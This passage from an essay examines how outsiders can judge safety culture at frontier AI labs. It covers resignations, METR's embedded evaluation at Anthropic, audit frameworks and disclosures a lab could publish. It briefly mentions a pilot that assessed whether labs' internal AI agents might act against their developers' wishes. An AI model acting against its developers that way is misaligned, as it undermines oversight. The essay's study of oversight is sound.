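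Before OpenAI withdrew its restrictive exit agreements in May 2024, silence from former staff was weak evidence that they had no concerns, and the few public accounts deserved a lot of weight. Speaking out has probably become easier since then, so the same number of public resignations should be less alarming in 2026 than in 2023. But OpenAI's dismissals in October may have made some people more cautious again.

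The example also assumes that people resign independently, but colleagues often leave together, or one person's letter persuades another to write one. If one exit prompted the other two, the three are closer to one event than to three. With a 50% chance that a person who leaves speaks publicly, the healthy lab would average one public resignation a year, and seeing one would put the chance that the lab is troubled at only about 17%.

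What departing employees say can tell outsiders more about a lab's culture than how many leave. When former staff say that managers refused most of their requests for computing power, they are describing decisions that other people can confirm or deny. Coxon's warning was far more widely read, but it was mostly about how people at the labs think, which is harder for outsiders to check.

### Evaluators inside the labs

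Since early 2026, some outsiders have been able to examine labs' internal AI models directly. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a month-long pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess how likely the AI agents these companies use internally were to act against their developers' wishes. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning.

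METR had staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), their work was equivalent to that of about two and a half full-time people, and they held about fifteen interviews and saw internal data on computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models free for the work. During that stay, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team access much like an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team's six members had company equipment and workspace in Anthropic's offices.

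OpenAI's four embedded assessors, announced in November, are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Right to publish | Anthropic can't veto a report | They publish independently, but OpenAI can request a delay |
| Redaction | Anthropic can remove non-public information, and METR can reveal that it did | OpenAI can remove confidential information |

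METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR had the right to reveal redactions, and it disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers speed up. METR listed what kinds of important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what kinds are missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement about what that evidence meant.

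The assessment was about the speed of research, but it also gave some evidence about culture. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that Anthropic was less sure in a private version, which METR read. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also called an overall speedup of more than two "plausible". The public statement was defensible, but it left out a doubt that readers would have wanted to know about.

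In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but was less reassuring than the company about its early warning threshold, which METR thought the models had plausibly already crossed. Outsiders could not have reached that conclusion from the public report alone. A large part of a lab's safety culture is how staff describe ambiguous results to people who can't check them.

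Some critics think arrangements like this give false comfort. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, too little independence and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a building that also hosts lab staff. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have to step aside. It is harder to write a rule about friendship than one about finances, such as Anthropic's own standard that an evaluator should not own shares in the company.

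The November reports weaken this criticism somewhat, since METR disagreed with Anthropic in public and disclosed the redactions. But Gyges is right that METR lacks authority. It can describe a problem but can't make Anthropic fix it, and Anthropic could end its access. METR itself said in an earlier post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had not meant to claim to have audited anything or to be providing meaningful oversight.

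Fifteen interviews are also too few to learn much about the culture of a company with more than 5,000 employees. If one employee in ten has had a safety concern brushed aside, fifteen random interviews would miss all of those employees about 21% of the time, and thirty would miss them all about 4% of the time. METR probably chose people for their knowledge of AI research rather than at random, which made sense for its question but would be a poor way to study culture.

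### How an auditor could assess culture

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes going further than embedded evaluation by having auditors examine a whole company, including how it makes safety decisions. They would use non-public evidence such as governance records, internal allocations of computing power and interviews with staff. Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, wrote the paper with more than 40 others.

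One proposed framework for auditing AI labs has four levels of assurance. At level 1, roughly the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. At level 2, the near-term goal for the leading labs, auditors use more non-public information and examine the company as a whole. At level 4 they could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to audit at level 3 or 4. An assessment of culture would presumably need at least level 2.

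Brundage and colleagues treat safety culture as slow to change, so auditors would study it in depth from time to time rather than monitor it constantly. A new model or a serious incident would trigger an extra review. That seems sensible for most companies, though a mass resignation or a merger of safety teams could change a lab's culture faster than Brundage and colleagues expect. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and these organisations could gain from more demand for audits.

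The proposal leaves open how to study a culture, which older industries have more experience doing. For nuclear plants, the International Atomic Energy Agency recommends combining documents, questionnaires, interviews, focus groups and direct observation. Assessors describe how people behave before comparing it with how they should behave, which makes it harder for assessors to find only what they expected. Airlines use line operations safety audits, in which a trained observer sits in the cockpit on ordinary flights and records how the crew handles problems. The airline promises not to punish anyone for what the observer sees.

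At an AI lab, an auditor could combine these methods in roughly this order:

1. Choose some past decisions, such as the last ten launches and every request to delay one. For each decision, use dated messages and test results to work out who knew what and when.
2. Send all staff a confidential questionnaire, including those in sales and training, and repeat the same questions every year.
3. Interview a random sample of current and former staff. Questions about events, such as "When did you last ask for more time, and what happened?", are harder to answer with a slogan than questions about values.
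4. Sit in on launch meetings for a few months.
5. Compare the answers of managers with those of their staff, and both with the records.

The last step can reveal a gap between senior managers and other staff, like the one the Boeing panel found. An average of everyone's answers would have hidden that gap.

The questionnaire's value depends heavily on its response rate. Suppose a lab got the same 37% as the Federal Aviation Administration's 2023 survey, and 80% of those who replied said that they could raise concerns without fear. The true figure for the whole workforce could be anywhere from 30% to 93%, depending on the views of those who didn't reply, so the survey couldn't show whether the lab met the Future of Life Institute's suggested target of 70%. With a 90% response rate and the same answers, the true figure would be between 72% and 82%, which would meet the target.

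An audit can still go wrong. People behave better when they are observed, at least for the first few weeks. On a team of six, a confidential complaint may not stay anonymous for long. An auditor who depends on the company for fees has a reason to be lenient, which is why Brundage and colleagues want to explore other ways of paying auditors. An auditor who expects a good culture to produce few complaints could mistake a healthy lab for an unhealthy one, or the reverse, since the better hospital teams in Amy Edmondson's study reported more errors.

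### What a company could publish

A lab doesn't have to wait for an auditor. It could publish a few facts each year that would tell outsiders more than any of the scorecards:

- which posts have the power to stop a launch, and who can overrule them
- how many launches the company reviewed, how often someone asked for a delay or a halt, and how often they got one
- how many working days safety staff had with the final version of each major model
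- how many people did safety work under a fixed definition, how many left, and whether their exit terms limited what they could say
- the results of a staff survey, with its questions and response rate

Outsiders can learn little from the number of halts unless they also know how many were requested. Two labs might each launch 20 models and products in a year without halting any. At the first, nobody asked for a halt, while at the second, safety staff asked six times and executives refused every time. Even at the first lab, outsiders would need the survey to judge whether staff had no worries or had learned not to mention them.

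Companies could manipulate these numbers, for example by recording trivial delays as halts. Publishing the length of each delay would help, and an embedded assessor could check the list against internal records in a few days. Wang and colleagues similarly suggest that, six months after making a promise, a company should publish what it has done to keep it, and ideally which of those steps it would not have taken otherwise.

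Secrecy is a poor reason for a lab to refuse to disclose how often its safety staff ask for delays and get them. Anthropic understandably redacted details that might help rivals speed up their research, but learning that its safety staff asked for four delays last year and got three would not help a rival train a better model.
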